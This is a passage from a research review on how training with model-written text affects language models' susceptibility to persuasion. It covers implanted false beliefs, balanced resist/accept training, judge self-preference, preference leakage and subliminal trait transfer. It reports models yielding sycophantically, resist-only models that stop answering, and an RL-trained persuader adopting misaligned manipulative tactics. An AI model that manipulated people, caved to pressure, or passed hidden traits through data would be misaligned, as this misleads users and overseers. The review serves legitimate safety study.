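| Trained on documents about one false claim (average of 25 models) | 96.3% | 34.3% |
| Trained to accept claims in its prompt | 95.8% | 11.6% |

If these averages were acceptance rates, the sensitivity $d'$ would fall from about 4.0 to 2.2 in the models trained on one claim, and the criterion $c$ would fall from 0.40 to −0.69. The models would have become worse at telling real things from invented ones and more likely to say "real" in general. This calculation is rough because a model's probability is not a yes-or-no decision.

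Many of the false claims involved made-up theorems, effects or people, so the models may have learned specifically to treat unfamiliar names as real. An assistant with this weakness might more readily believe that an invented charity exists, but the test doesn't show whether it would also accept a bad argument.

The training mixture may explain part of the damage. The model that learned to accept claims in its prompt had trained on documents about more than 1,000 claims, yet it lost less of this ability than models trained on documents about a single claim. Its mixture also included ordinary conversations and true claims, whereas Sutradhar and Roger mention no such material for the single-claim models. Slocum and colleagues didn't run this test, but their models might have lost less of the ability because the training mixture had as many web pages as synthetic documents.

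General damage from fine-tuning could also be mistaken for gullibility. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* that some models they trained with this method did worse on standard benchmarks. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, trailed off into random text or web-style documents in roughly 2% to 10% of its replies.

A better test would compare the cake model with a copy trained on the same number of documents, by the same writer, that give the correct temperature of 350°F. Researchers would show both models texts on unrelated subjects, half of them containing an error, and ask whether each text is accurate. They would also give the models sound and unsound arguments for changing an answer. If the cake model did worse than the copy only on cakes, the effect would be specific to the claim. If it also accepted more unsound arguments than the copy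 on other subjects, but no more sound ones, it would have become worse at telling them apart. If both models got worse by a similar amount, that would suggest the cause was the synthetic text or the fine-tuning itself.

To test persuasive text, the researchers would need a third copy trained on documents that argue for 450°F rather than merely assume it. They should also vary the number of false claims, since many different falsehoods might teach a broader habit than one repeated falsehood. For that part, Slocum and colleagues could start with a single Llama 3.1 8B model in which they had already implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, setting aside 20 more facts that they didn't implant. They used that model only to study its internal activity.

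## Experiments that teach a model how to respond to persuasion

Training a model on documents that assert a false claim changes what it accepts as true, but doesn't teach it how to answer someone who argues for the claim. Other experiments put the argument in the conversation and trained the model on its reply. Similar model-written persuasion then made models easier or harder to persuade, depending on which replies the training rewarded. Rewarding only resistance often made models reject good arguments too. Rewarding models for both resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones worked better, mainly on questions they were already fairly likely to answer correctly.

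### Rewarding resistance, acceptance or both

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discussed trivia questions. Each model first answered alone, because a model that sees another's answer tends to adopt it. The models then took turns as persuader and listener. The persuader wrote three versions of each message, one relying on logic, one on emotion and one on its own credibility. The listener wrote two replies, one when instructed to agree and one when instructed never to change its answer. Each version started a new branch in a tree of possible dialogues. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

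The researchers scored each message $y$ by counting the correct answers from that point on:

$$v(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{replies}(y)} v(y')$$

Here $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the message gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all direct replies to it.

Suppose the listener correctly says that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931, and the persuader insists on 1998. If the listener sticks to 1931, its reply scores 1, plus a point for every later message in the reply's branches that also gives 1931. If the listener concedes, its reply scores 0 and the branch ends, because the models now agree. The higher-scoring reply becomes the preferred response in a preference pair. If the listener had started with 1998 and the persuader had argued for 1931, the same rule would have favoured conceding, because the preference depends on which answer is true, whatever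 tactic the persuader uses.

The balanced model was trained on equal numbers of pairs that rewarded resisting persuasion and pairs that rewarded accepting it. Two other versions were each trained on only one kind. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on the smaller models' dialogues. The first column comes from FARM, a test in which an adversary argues for false answers over several rounds. The other two columns come from new trivia dialogues. The ± figures are standard deviations across three training runs.

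| Llama 3.1 70B | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% ± 0.8 | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% ± 2.1 | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% ± 13.6 | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% ± 4.0 | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The accept-only pairs rewarded the model for yielding to persuasion that led to correct answers, but the model also became much more likely to adopt false answers. It had apparently learned to yield in general, since none of its examples showed when to resist.

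Resist-only training had the opposite problem. The model corrected only 13.7% of its wrong answers when the persuader was right. Results also varied so much between runs that its lead over balanced training in resisting misinformation may be due to chance. In some runs the model stopped answering questions altogether, and its average accuracy on ordinary trivia fell from 73.1% to 43.9% before anyone challenged its answers. This may partly explain the low figure of 15.1%, since a model that won't answer is hard to misinform.

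Balanced training helped the smaller models less. Llama 3.1 8B's misinformation rate fell from 54.4% to 38.4%, but Mistral 7B's fell only from 44.0% to 41.8%. On the part of FARM that covers common misconceptions, Mistral's rate rose from 31.1% to 55.2%.

The researchers tested emotional appeals only on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model adopted misinformation in 48.1% of cases, compared with 52.4% after accept-only training, 26.6% after resist-only training and 32.3% after balanced training. The accept-only rate varied by 16.3 points between runs, so it isn't clearly higher than the original model's. The resist-only and balanced rates varied by less than 3 points. The persuaders in the training dialogues also used emotional appeals, so these results don't show how the models would handle an unfamiliar tactic.

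Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when the balanced Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. How confident each message sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to compare the answers and pick the more plausible one. This is useful for trivia, but it would help much less with an appeal from an unfamiliar charity, because the model has little prior information about whether the charity is genuine.

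### Balanced training on knowledge and safety

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes Holistic DPO, which applies direct preference optimisation to a similar mixture. The researchers took 2,246 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety topics such as toxicity, and used half of them for training. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the persuasive messages, some arguing for the right answer and others for a plausible wrong one. Each message asserted an answer. Six kinds of message then supported it with evidence, logic, an expert, an institution, a hopeful appeal, or an appeal to fear or guilt, while a seventh only repeated the assertion.

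GPT-4o-mini also wrote the preferred replies, which refuted misleading messages and accepted corrections. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the rejected replies itself. A resist-only version left out the examples of accepting corrections.

After three misleading messages, the original Llama got 4.21% of the safety questions right, and the Holistic DPO version got 76.54%. On knowledge questions, accuracy rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%. The safety gain partly reflects better answers before any persuasion, as initial accuracy on those questions rose from 72% to 89%.

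The next table removes that effect by giving the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected and the share of initially right answers that it abandoned. The $d'$ columns give the sensitivity measure from signal detection, calculated from these two rates. These values are rough because the rates come from different questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety: corrected | Safety: misled | Safety: $d'$ | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Knowledge: $d'$ |
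|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.0 | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.4 |
| Told to be cautious | 87.3% | 81.1% | 0.3 | 98.6% | 94.8% | 0.6 |
| Resist-only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.4 |
| Holistic DPO | 70.3% | 14.0% | 1.6 | 89.4% | 73.5% | 0.6 |

Training a model only to resist persuasion mostly made it stubborn. On safety questions, the model rejected about 99% of both valid and misleading arguments. On knowledge questions, it became far less likely to change its answer but no better at judging when it should.

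Holistic DPO did much better on safety questions, but the right answer to those is always the safe one, so the model could do well by recognising the safe option and ignoring the argument. It also started with a wrong answer on only about 52 of the test questions, a small sample for measuring how often it accepts corrections. On knowledge questions, the model was initially right only 37% of the time, so it had little reliable knowledge to check a message against. Its $d'$ on those questions was about the same as the original model's when instructed to be cautious.

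Emotional appeals were the least effective way to mislead the seven open models in the benchmark, changing about 66% of right answers, while simply repeating an assertion changed 76%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were easier to mislead with claimed evidence (41%) than with emotional appeals (34% to 35%) or repetition (32%). The experiment with image judges had similar results.

The benchmark also helps interpret the claim that newer open models are more sycophantic. On safety questions, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 75% of its right answers, up from 44% for Qwen2 7B, but it also accepted 66% of valid corrections, up from 33%. Mistral's newer version changed the same way, so both families seem to have become more compliant in general. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Llama 3 8B in both respects, abandoning more right answers (94% against 81%) and accepting fewer valid corrections (72% against 91%).

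### Training models on their own failures

A third approach is to find the arguments that persuade a particular model and train it to answer them. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* tested this on six models with yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote up to four rounds of messages arguing for the wrong answer.

Before any training, resistance varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0% on general facts and 42.9% on medicine, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.3% and 1.5%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 49.3% across the three subjects, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 32.5%. Asking the models to state their confidence as they answered lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject.

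For the training experiment, they collected questions on which each model had given in at least once. They trained the model on 400 of these cases to identify the persuader's tactic and resist it, then tested it on another 100. They also tried, without any training, instructing the model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments.

| Model | Original | With instruction | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
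| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the problem in GPT-4o-mini but barely helped the Llama models, which improved more with the instruction. This difference may come from the training procedure as much as from the models. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o-mini and a compressed, lower-cost method for the others, and 400 examples may have been too few for some models.

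Even the 98.6% resistance score may not show better judgement. An instruction alone brought GPT-4o-mini to 95.0%, so the model could already resist persuasion when told to. The resistance scores also cover only misleading persuasion.

### The cost of holding firm

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, built a test to distinguish models that refuse to change their answers from models that change them only when given good evidence. The model receives clues of known reliability about a hidden fact, so the researchers can calculate how likely it should consider each possibility. A user then disagrees with the model's answer. The model should take the disagreement into account if the test describes the user as a reliable witness, but not if the user's reports are no better than chance, because then the disagreement is only pressure.

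A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned only to resist pressure did so even when the pressure was phrased in new ways, but it updated on real evidence just 1% of the time. Fine-tuning produced a model that both resisted pressure and updated on evidence only when the training explicitly covered both.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its reinforcement learning reward, which has separate terms for ignoring pressure and responding to evidence. This makes sense because a model can do one without the other.

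Rewarding models for both resisting pressure and responding to evidence doesn't always improve both. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on four sets of questions. For pressure, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. For evidence, the model received a reference note that supported the right answer. Training against pressure made models yield less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 they also became less responsive to evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 33 percentage points less often and corrected its mistakes about 50 percentage points less often. Training on both goals together improved both in nine of the 16 combinations.

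Pressure-only training failed in four cases, all with Qwen3-8B, the model that resisted best before training. Its rate of yielding rose by 5 to 17 percentage points. Training on examples where the correct response is to resist can therefore backfire, at least in a model that rarely gives in.

Ma and colleagues also examined the models' internals and found that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence rely on many of the same components. This may explain why training one often changes the other. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar trade-off for prompts. They told 23 models that several other models unanimously disagreed with them. Instructions that made the models keep more right answers also made them accept fewer corrections. One instruction raised resistance to wrong answers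 by 7.9 points and lowered acceptance of corrections by 15.3.

Only reasoning avoided the trade-off between resistance and acceptance, and only on questions whose answers the models could work out for themselves. On those questions, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6. On difficult science questions and factual recall, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. This fits the results of balanced training, since a model needs an independent way to check claims before it can tell which arguments to reject.

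A comparison in medicine shows that training methods can differ in how they balance resisting misleading pressure with accepting valid evidence. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) pressured models for three rounds after they answered correctly. The user repeatedly expressed doubt, posed as a senior doctor, gave a plausible but wrong physiological argument, or warned that the answer was unsafe. The researchers trained models on DeepSeek-R1's replies to such pressure, after GPT-4o checked the replies and experts reviewed some of them. In a separate test, they gave models valid evidence against wrong answers.

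| Training method | Kept a right answer under pressure | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 11.2% | 98.0% |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | 61.4% | 78.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99.8% | 59.7% |

The original Llama 3.1 8B kept only 1.6% of its right answers under pressure. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, their own method had the highest overall score, 90.0%. That score favours firmness, because the models started with the right answer about three quarters of the time. Their model still accepted most valid corrections, though a doctor might prefer one that is easier to correct.

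The same study supports the hypothesis that examples of responses to persuasion determine how training affects a model's resistance. When the researchers trained Llama only on correct reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produced before any pressure, the share of right answers Llama kept rose to just 6.4%. Adding DeepSeek-R1's replies under pressure raised that share to 99.8%. Training on a capable model's reasoning was therefore not enough without examples of how to answer a challenge.

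### New tactics and new subjects

Resistance often carries over to new subjects. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on trivia and reduced misinformation on most of the FARM questions, at least in the Llama models. Xiao and colleagues trained on medical questions, and their model then kept between 63% and 86% of its right answers on the four parts of FARM, up from between 25% and 50%. But FARM contains only misleading persuasion, so it can't test whether discernment also carried over. The negotiation game in which Sadab and colleagues taught a model to refuse has the same limitation.

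Debates between models are a better test because the other side is sometimes right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the untrained 8-billion-parameter one on commonsense questions, a subject outside the training data. When the larger model spoke first, balanced training raised the pair's average accuracy after discussion from 73.2% to 78.5%. When the smaller model spoke first, the training made little difference (78.5% without it, 77.7% with it). Balanced training seems to have kept the larger model from giving in too easily while leaving it useful as a partner.

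There is less evidence about new tactics. Tan and colleagues tested on new questions but kept the same seven kinds of message. Yang and Yeung varied the wording of the pressure, which is a smaller change than moving from a factual dispute to a fundraising story. A useful test for the donor's assistant would mix genuine and fraudulent appeals in styles absent from training, and let the assistant consult a charity register. An assistant with good judgement would give to the genuine charities and decline the others, however moving the appeals were.

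### Learning to recognise bad arguments

Researchers can also teach a model to recognise faulty or manipulative text rather than respond to it. *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) started with real health claims that misrepresent scientific papers. GPT-5 read passages from the papers and wrote new fallacious arguments, each with a label such as "false dilemma" or "hasty generalisation". The researchers then trained other models to classify these arguments, with the argument in the prompt and its label as the training target.

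The models became much better at labelling 454 real fallacies. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels, rose from 0.334 to 0.711 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had scored 0.649 in earlier research without this training. In a control experiment, training another model, Phi-4, on nonsense text with the original labels lowered its score from 0.550 to 0.512, whereas training it on the same number of synthetic fallacies raised its score to 0.622. The model therefore learned something useful from the content of the fallacies.

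This is good evidence that labelled examples of bad arguments can improve recognition. It doesn't show that exposure alone would do the same, because Poliakov and Shvai didn't train a model on the fallacies without labels. The gains were also uneven. Llama 2 13B became much better at spotting arguments that leave out relevant evidence (its score rose from 0.110 to 0.954) but worse at spotting false equivalence (its score fell from 0.614 to 0.479).

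Every argument in the test contained a fallacy, and the model only had to name the type. A model that considered every argument fallacious would not have been penalised, so the test can't measure whether a model can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Recognition may also fail to change behaviour, as it did for some models in the negotiation tournament.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to persuade can weaken its ability to detect fabricated claims. The model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only successful persuasion, and it discovered effective but misaligned tactics. This is some of the most direct evidence for the erosion hypothesis, because the model learned from persuasive messages it had written itself. However, a model that misses more fabrications won't necessarily yield to more requests.

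The researchers also showed the model honest persuasive dialogues before the reinforcement learning. This helped at first, but the model quickly returned to misaligned tactics during training. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's dialogues still stayed more aligned than untreated models at the same point in training, though. Good examples early in training may offer limited protection if a later stage rewards persuasion regardless of the tactics used.

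A detector may also learn to recognise machine-written text instead of manipulation. *Hide-and-Shill* (2025), a system for detecting market manipulation, combines 100,000 real Twitter posts with 20,000 written by a DeepSeek model. All the model-written posts are manipulative, compared with 8.7% of the real ones, so a model wrote about 70% of the manipulative examples. A detector trained on this mixture could do well by relying on writing style, but might then miss a manipulative post by a person or flag an honest one by a model. Adding honest model-written posts would make style less useful for detecting manipulation.

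## Whether training on machine-written text makes models favour it

Training on thousands of model-written appeals will make a model better at predicting new ones. If models also rate predictable text more highly, this training could lead the model to overrate such appeals, even if the training data included no replies to them. This would explain how the effect proposed by the familiarity hypothesis could arise.

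### Predictable text and higher ratings

Researchers measure predictability with perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens on which the model's training loss is $L$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L/N}$$

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a phrase in an appeal probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so $L$ is $-\log 0.01$ and the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/4}$, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. After training on similar appeals, the probabilities might rise to 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, which lowers the perplexity to about 1.6. The minimum perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model predicts every token with certainty.

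It is less clear that lower perplexity leads to more favourable judgements. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this with a public collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

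Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they looked for the cause in six open models. In four of them, low perplexity raised an answer's chance of winning more than it did with human judges. At equal perplexity, most of the models treated their own answers and other models' answers alike. The researchers conclude that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text. But one of the four rated its own answers slightly lower than people did, even though their perplexity was lower for it than that of other models' answers.

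Later studies suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own code when compared only on highly predictable outputs, though this bias almost disappeared on health questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that a label naming the author could change the score given to the same text, which familiarity can't explain.

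Search models, which rank documents instead of writing them, provide evidence about training itself. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) found that they overrate documents with low perplexity. But in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), the effect of fine-tuning depended on the dataset. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages that predates modern chatbots, made search models favour model-written text, so they can develop this preference without training on such text. Fine-tuning on another dataset, NQ320K, made them favour human text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that these preferences arise because search models learn to associate relevance with surface features of the passages labelled relevant in their training data.

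### Fine-tuning on human and model-written answers

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested directly whether the source of fine-tuning data changes a model's preferences. They started with Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions and instructions with human-written answers, and made versions with model-written answers. One Llama model wrote all the answers in the single-source versions, while four models from different developers, including Llama, wrote those in the multi-source versions. The researchers made both kinds using small, medium and large source models.

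They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the human answers and on the two datasets from small models, and Llama 3.1 70B on the human answers and on all six synthetic datasets. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other small models and 7.04 on human answers, so its perplexity on human writing could still fall a long way.

To measure preferences, the researchers took 100 news articles, each with a human summary and summaries by four models. The fine-tuned models saw every pair of summaries in both orders and chose the better one. A source's score $S$ is the average probability that the judge gave to its summaries. The two biases are

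$$\text{self-preference} = S_{\text{own}} - \bar{S}_{\text{other models}}$$

$$\text{pro-synthetic bias} = \bar{S}_{\text{all models}} - S_{\text{human}}$$

In a separate test, the judges rated each summary from 1 to 5 on its own. The last column of the table shows how many points higher they rated the models' summaries than the human ones.

| Judge and its training data | Self-preference (pairs) | Pro-synthetic bias (pairs) | Pro-synthetic bias (ratings) |
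|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B**, original | 0.258 | 0.558 | 0.57 |
| One small model | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.65 |
| Four small models | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.53 |
| Human | −0.013 | −0.013 | 0.44 |
| **Llama 70B**, original | 0.238 | 0.620 | 1.06 |
| One small model | 0.122 | 0.598 | 1.20 |
| One medium model | 0.179 | 0.613 | 1.20 |
| One large model | 0.149 | 0.613 | 1.23 |
| Four small models | 0.115 | 0.488 | 1.09 |
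| Four medium models | 0.126 | 0.608 | 1.42 |
| Four large models | 0.122 | 0.613 | 1.44 |
| Human | 0.060 | 0.498 | 0.83 |

In the paired comparisons, self-preference and pro-synthetic bias both fell after every kind of fine-tuning. Self-preference fell most after training on human answers. For each size of source model, it fell least when the answers came from a single model. In the 8B model, pro-synthetic bias also fell most after training on human answers, but in the 70B model it fell slightly more after training on answers from four small models.

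These results contradict the simple prediction. Training the 8B model on its own answers should have strengthened its taste for them, but its self-preference fell from 0.258 to 0.193. The same training made human answers harder for it to predict, raising their average perplexity from 8.3 to 11.0, yet its bias against human summaries also fell. Perplexity doesn't account for the 70B results either. After training on data from four medium models, the 70B model predicted human answers better than after training on data from four small models, but its pro-synthetic bias was higher. (The perplexities come from Dolly answers, not from the news summaries, so this comparison is indirect.)

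However, the paired test could hardly have detected an increase in bias towards synthetic summaries. The scores of the five sources always average 0.5, so the bias can't exceed 0.625, which is what a judge that never chose a human summary would have. The original models were already close to that limit, at 0.620 for the 70B model and 0.558 for the 8B model.

The individual ratings had more room to rise, and the 70B model's ratings changed as the familiarity argument predicts. Its bias towards synthetic text increased after training on each of the six synthetic datasets and fell only after training on human data. After training on answers from four large models, it rated the models' summaries about 0.37 points higher on average than before, while its rating of the human summaries barely changed (3.31, down from 3.32). The 8B model's bias rose slightly after training on single-source data and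 fell slightly after training on multi-source data. Schaffelder and Gatt give more weight to the paired results, but I think the ratings are the better test of whether the 70B model came to favour synthetic text.

The 8B model's near-zero biases after human training could mean that it had become fair or that it could no longer compare summaries. It chose every source's summaries about half the time, but so would a judge that always picked the first summary, because each pair appeared in both orders. When it rated summaries individually, it still gave the models' summaries 0.44 points more than the human ones. Its own writing had also deteriorated. Another model rated the quality of its replies to harmful requests at 2.79 out of 5, down from 4.95, under a rubric that counted a well-written refusal as a good reply.

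Training on human data still produced the lowest pro-synthetic bias in the ratings for both models. But the human answers averaged 79 tokens and the synthetic ones 243, so the difference may come partly from length. Training on human data also raised the 8B model's share of seriously harmful replies to plain harmful requests from 1% to 47%, compared with 2% to 4% after training on synthetic data. The study had no people judge the summaries, so some of the preference for the models' summaries may have been deserved.

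### Models that share training data

Self-preference can also fall because models become more alike. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the difference between how much a model favoured its own answers and how much three stronger models favoured them, to correct for answer quality. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 ChatGPT-generated conversations from UltraChat. Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5% to 2.1%, and Qwen's from 2.1% to 1.1%.

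After this training, the two models probably wrote more similar answers, so each had less of a distinct style to favour. Both could also have come to favour ChatGPT's style more, but the test wouldn't have shown this because it included no human answers. Chen and colleagues also found that one Llama model's self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% when another model rewrote both answers in the same engaging style.

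Preference leakage is a related effect in which a judge model favours models trained on its own output or a related model's. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three models that had written the answers then judged the trained models.

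The researchers compared how often each of two teachers chose its own student with how often the two teachers chose that student on average. If GPT-4o chose its student 60% of the time and Gemini chose the same student 40% of the time, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's excess would be 10 points, or 20% of that average. The leakage score averages this percentage excess over both teachers. With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. The effect appeared only in pairs that included Gemini, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama make similar choices.

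Leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic data in the students' training. It was weaker when the judge was a different model from the same developer as the teacher, with a score of 8.9% if the two were from the same series and 2.8% if they were not. Fine-tuning the students on the teachers' answers gave a score of 23.6%, while training them by preference optimisation on the teachers' verdicts gave 5.2%.

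The judges favoured their students' answers even though they could identify them only about as well as chance. A small classifier, however, could tell which teacher a student had learned from 82% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The students evidently picked up a style that their teachers favour.

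Preference leakage makes it plausible that a model would favour appeals written by a closely related model. But Li and colleagues trained only the models that wrote the answers, not the judges, so their experiment can't show whether training on a teacher's text gives a student model the teacher's preferences. The fundraising developer still needs a test of whether the new model favours appeals by the model that wrote its training data.

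### Do models favour model-written text in general?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. A small group of human assistants also chose between the descriptions without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often each group chose the model-written description.

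| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The difference is largest for products, whose descriptions are the most like a sales pitch. The product comparison is also the fairest, because the models wrote their descriptions from a list of facts taken from the human version. For films, the models had only the title and year, so the content could differ as well as the style. The human baseline is weak because it comes from only 13 human assistants, with six for each kind of item.

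The same data can show whether models favour their own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the public records and removed the effects of some models writing more attractively and some choosing model-written text more often. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would have detected a five-point preference 97% of the time. By comparison, models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Żatuchin's company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recalculate the figures from the public counts.

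If the taste is shared, the fundraising developer can't avoid the problem by having a different model write the appeals. Other studies find more favouritism towards particular models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested four families of open models as judges of other models' answers, and Żatuchin reports that the judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested models that screen job applications. According to the abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models consistently preferred CVs they had written to those by people or other models, with a bias against human-written CVs of 68% to 88%.

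The preference for model-written text doesn't extend to every kind of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, models chose AI-written passages about half the time when they weren't told who wrote each passage. The rate fell to about 40% when the AI passages were correctly labelled, and rose to just over 60% when they were wrongly labelled as human-written. Models can therefore strongly prefer model-written product descriptions and still be biased against text they are told a model wrote.

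### Liking the style and accepting the claim

The donor's assistant could find an appeal beautifully written and still ask for the charity's registration number. Most of the studies above measured only whether models liked the writing, by asking which text was better. The product experiment comes closer to measuring persuasion because the models chose what to buy. But both descriptions were of the same product, so the models lost nothing by choosing either one, and a slight preference for one style could decide the choice. The experiment doesn't show that polished writing would lead a model to buy a worse product or one that doesn't exist.

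Models' preference for their own text may disappear when they read for facts. *LLMs are biased evaluators but not biased for retrieval augmented generation* (2025), as summarised by Żatuchin, found self-preference when the prompt was about style but none when models used passages to answer factual questions. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models a retrieved passage and a model-written one, and according to Żatuchin, models relied more on their own passages. However, a model's own passage usually matches the answer the model would give without it, so this agreement could explain the result just as well as style could.

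Evidence from persuasion studies is also mixed, since the models tested by Laustsen and colleagues differed in how easily copies of themselves persuaded them. Slocum and colleagues measured both belief in a claim and how realistic the documents seemed after training, but their documents taught the claim directly, so their results can't isolate the effect of a familiar style.

No known study has trained a model on model-written persuasive text and then measured both how much it likes the style and how readily it accepts the claims. The developer could do this by extending the earlier test of genuine and fraudulent appeals so that a person and a model each write a version of every appeal from the same facts. If familiarity with the style weakens the assistant's judgement, training on model-written appeals should make it send money to more fraudulent causes when a model wrote the appeal than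 when a person did. If the training only makes it rate the model's versions as better written, its taste has changed but not its resistance to persuasion.

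## What models pass on when trained on each other's output

According to the inheritance hypothesis, a model trained on the output of an easily persuaded model could become easily persuaded itself, even if the training text contains no persuasive appeals. If each model trains on text written by the previous one, a slight tendency towards persuasive writing could also grow with each generation.

### How a trait can pass through numbers

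In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the clearest evidence that models can inherit traits from each other's output. They found that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the procedure step by step with open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The teacher was an ordinary chat model with an added instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." It received short sequences of numbers between 0 and 999 and continued each one with up to ten more. The researchers collected 30,000 continuations, threw out any that weren't correctly formatted, and kept 10,000. They fine-tuned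 a student, a fresh copy of the same chat model without the instruction, on these numbers. A control student received the same training on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction. They then asked both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal was.

One of the largest effects came from a Qwen teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump. Its student named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a trait teacher's number sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

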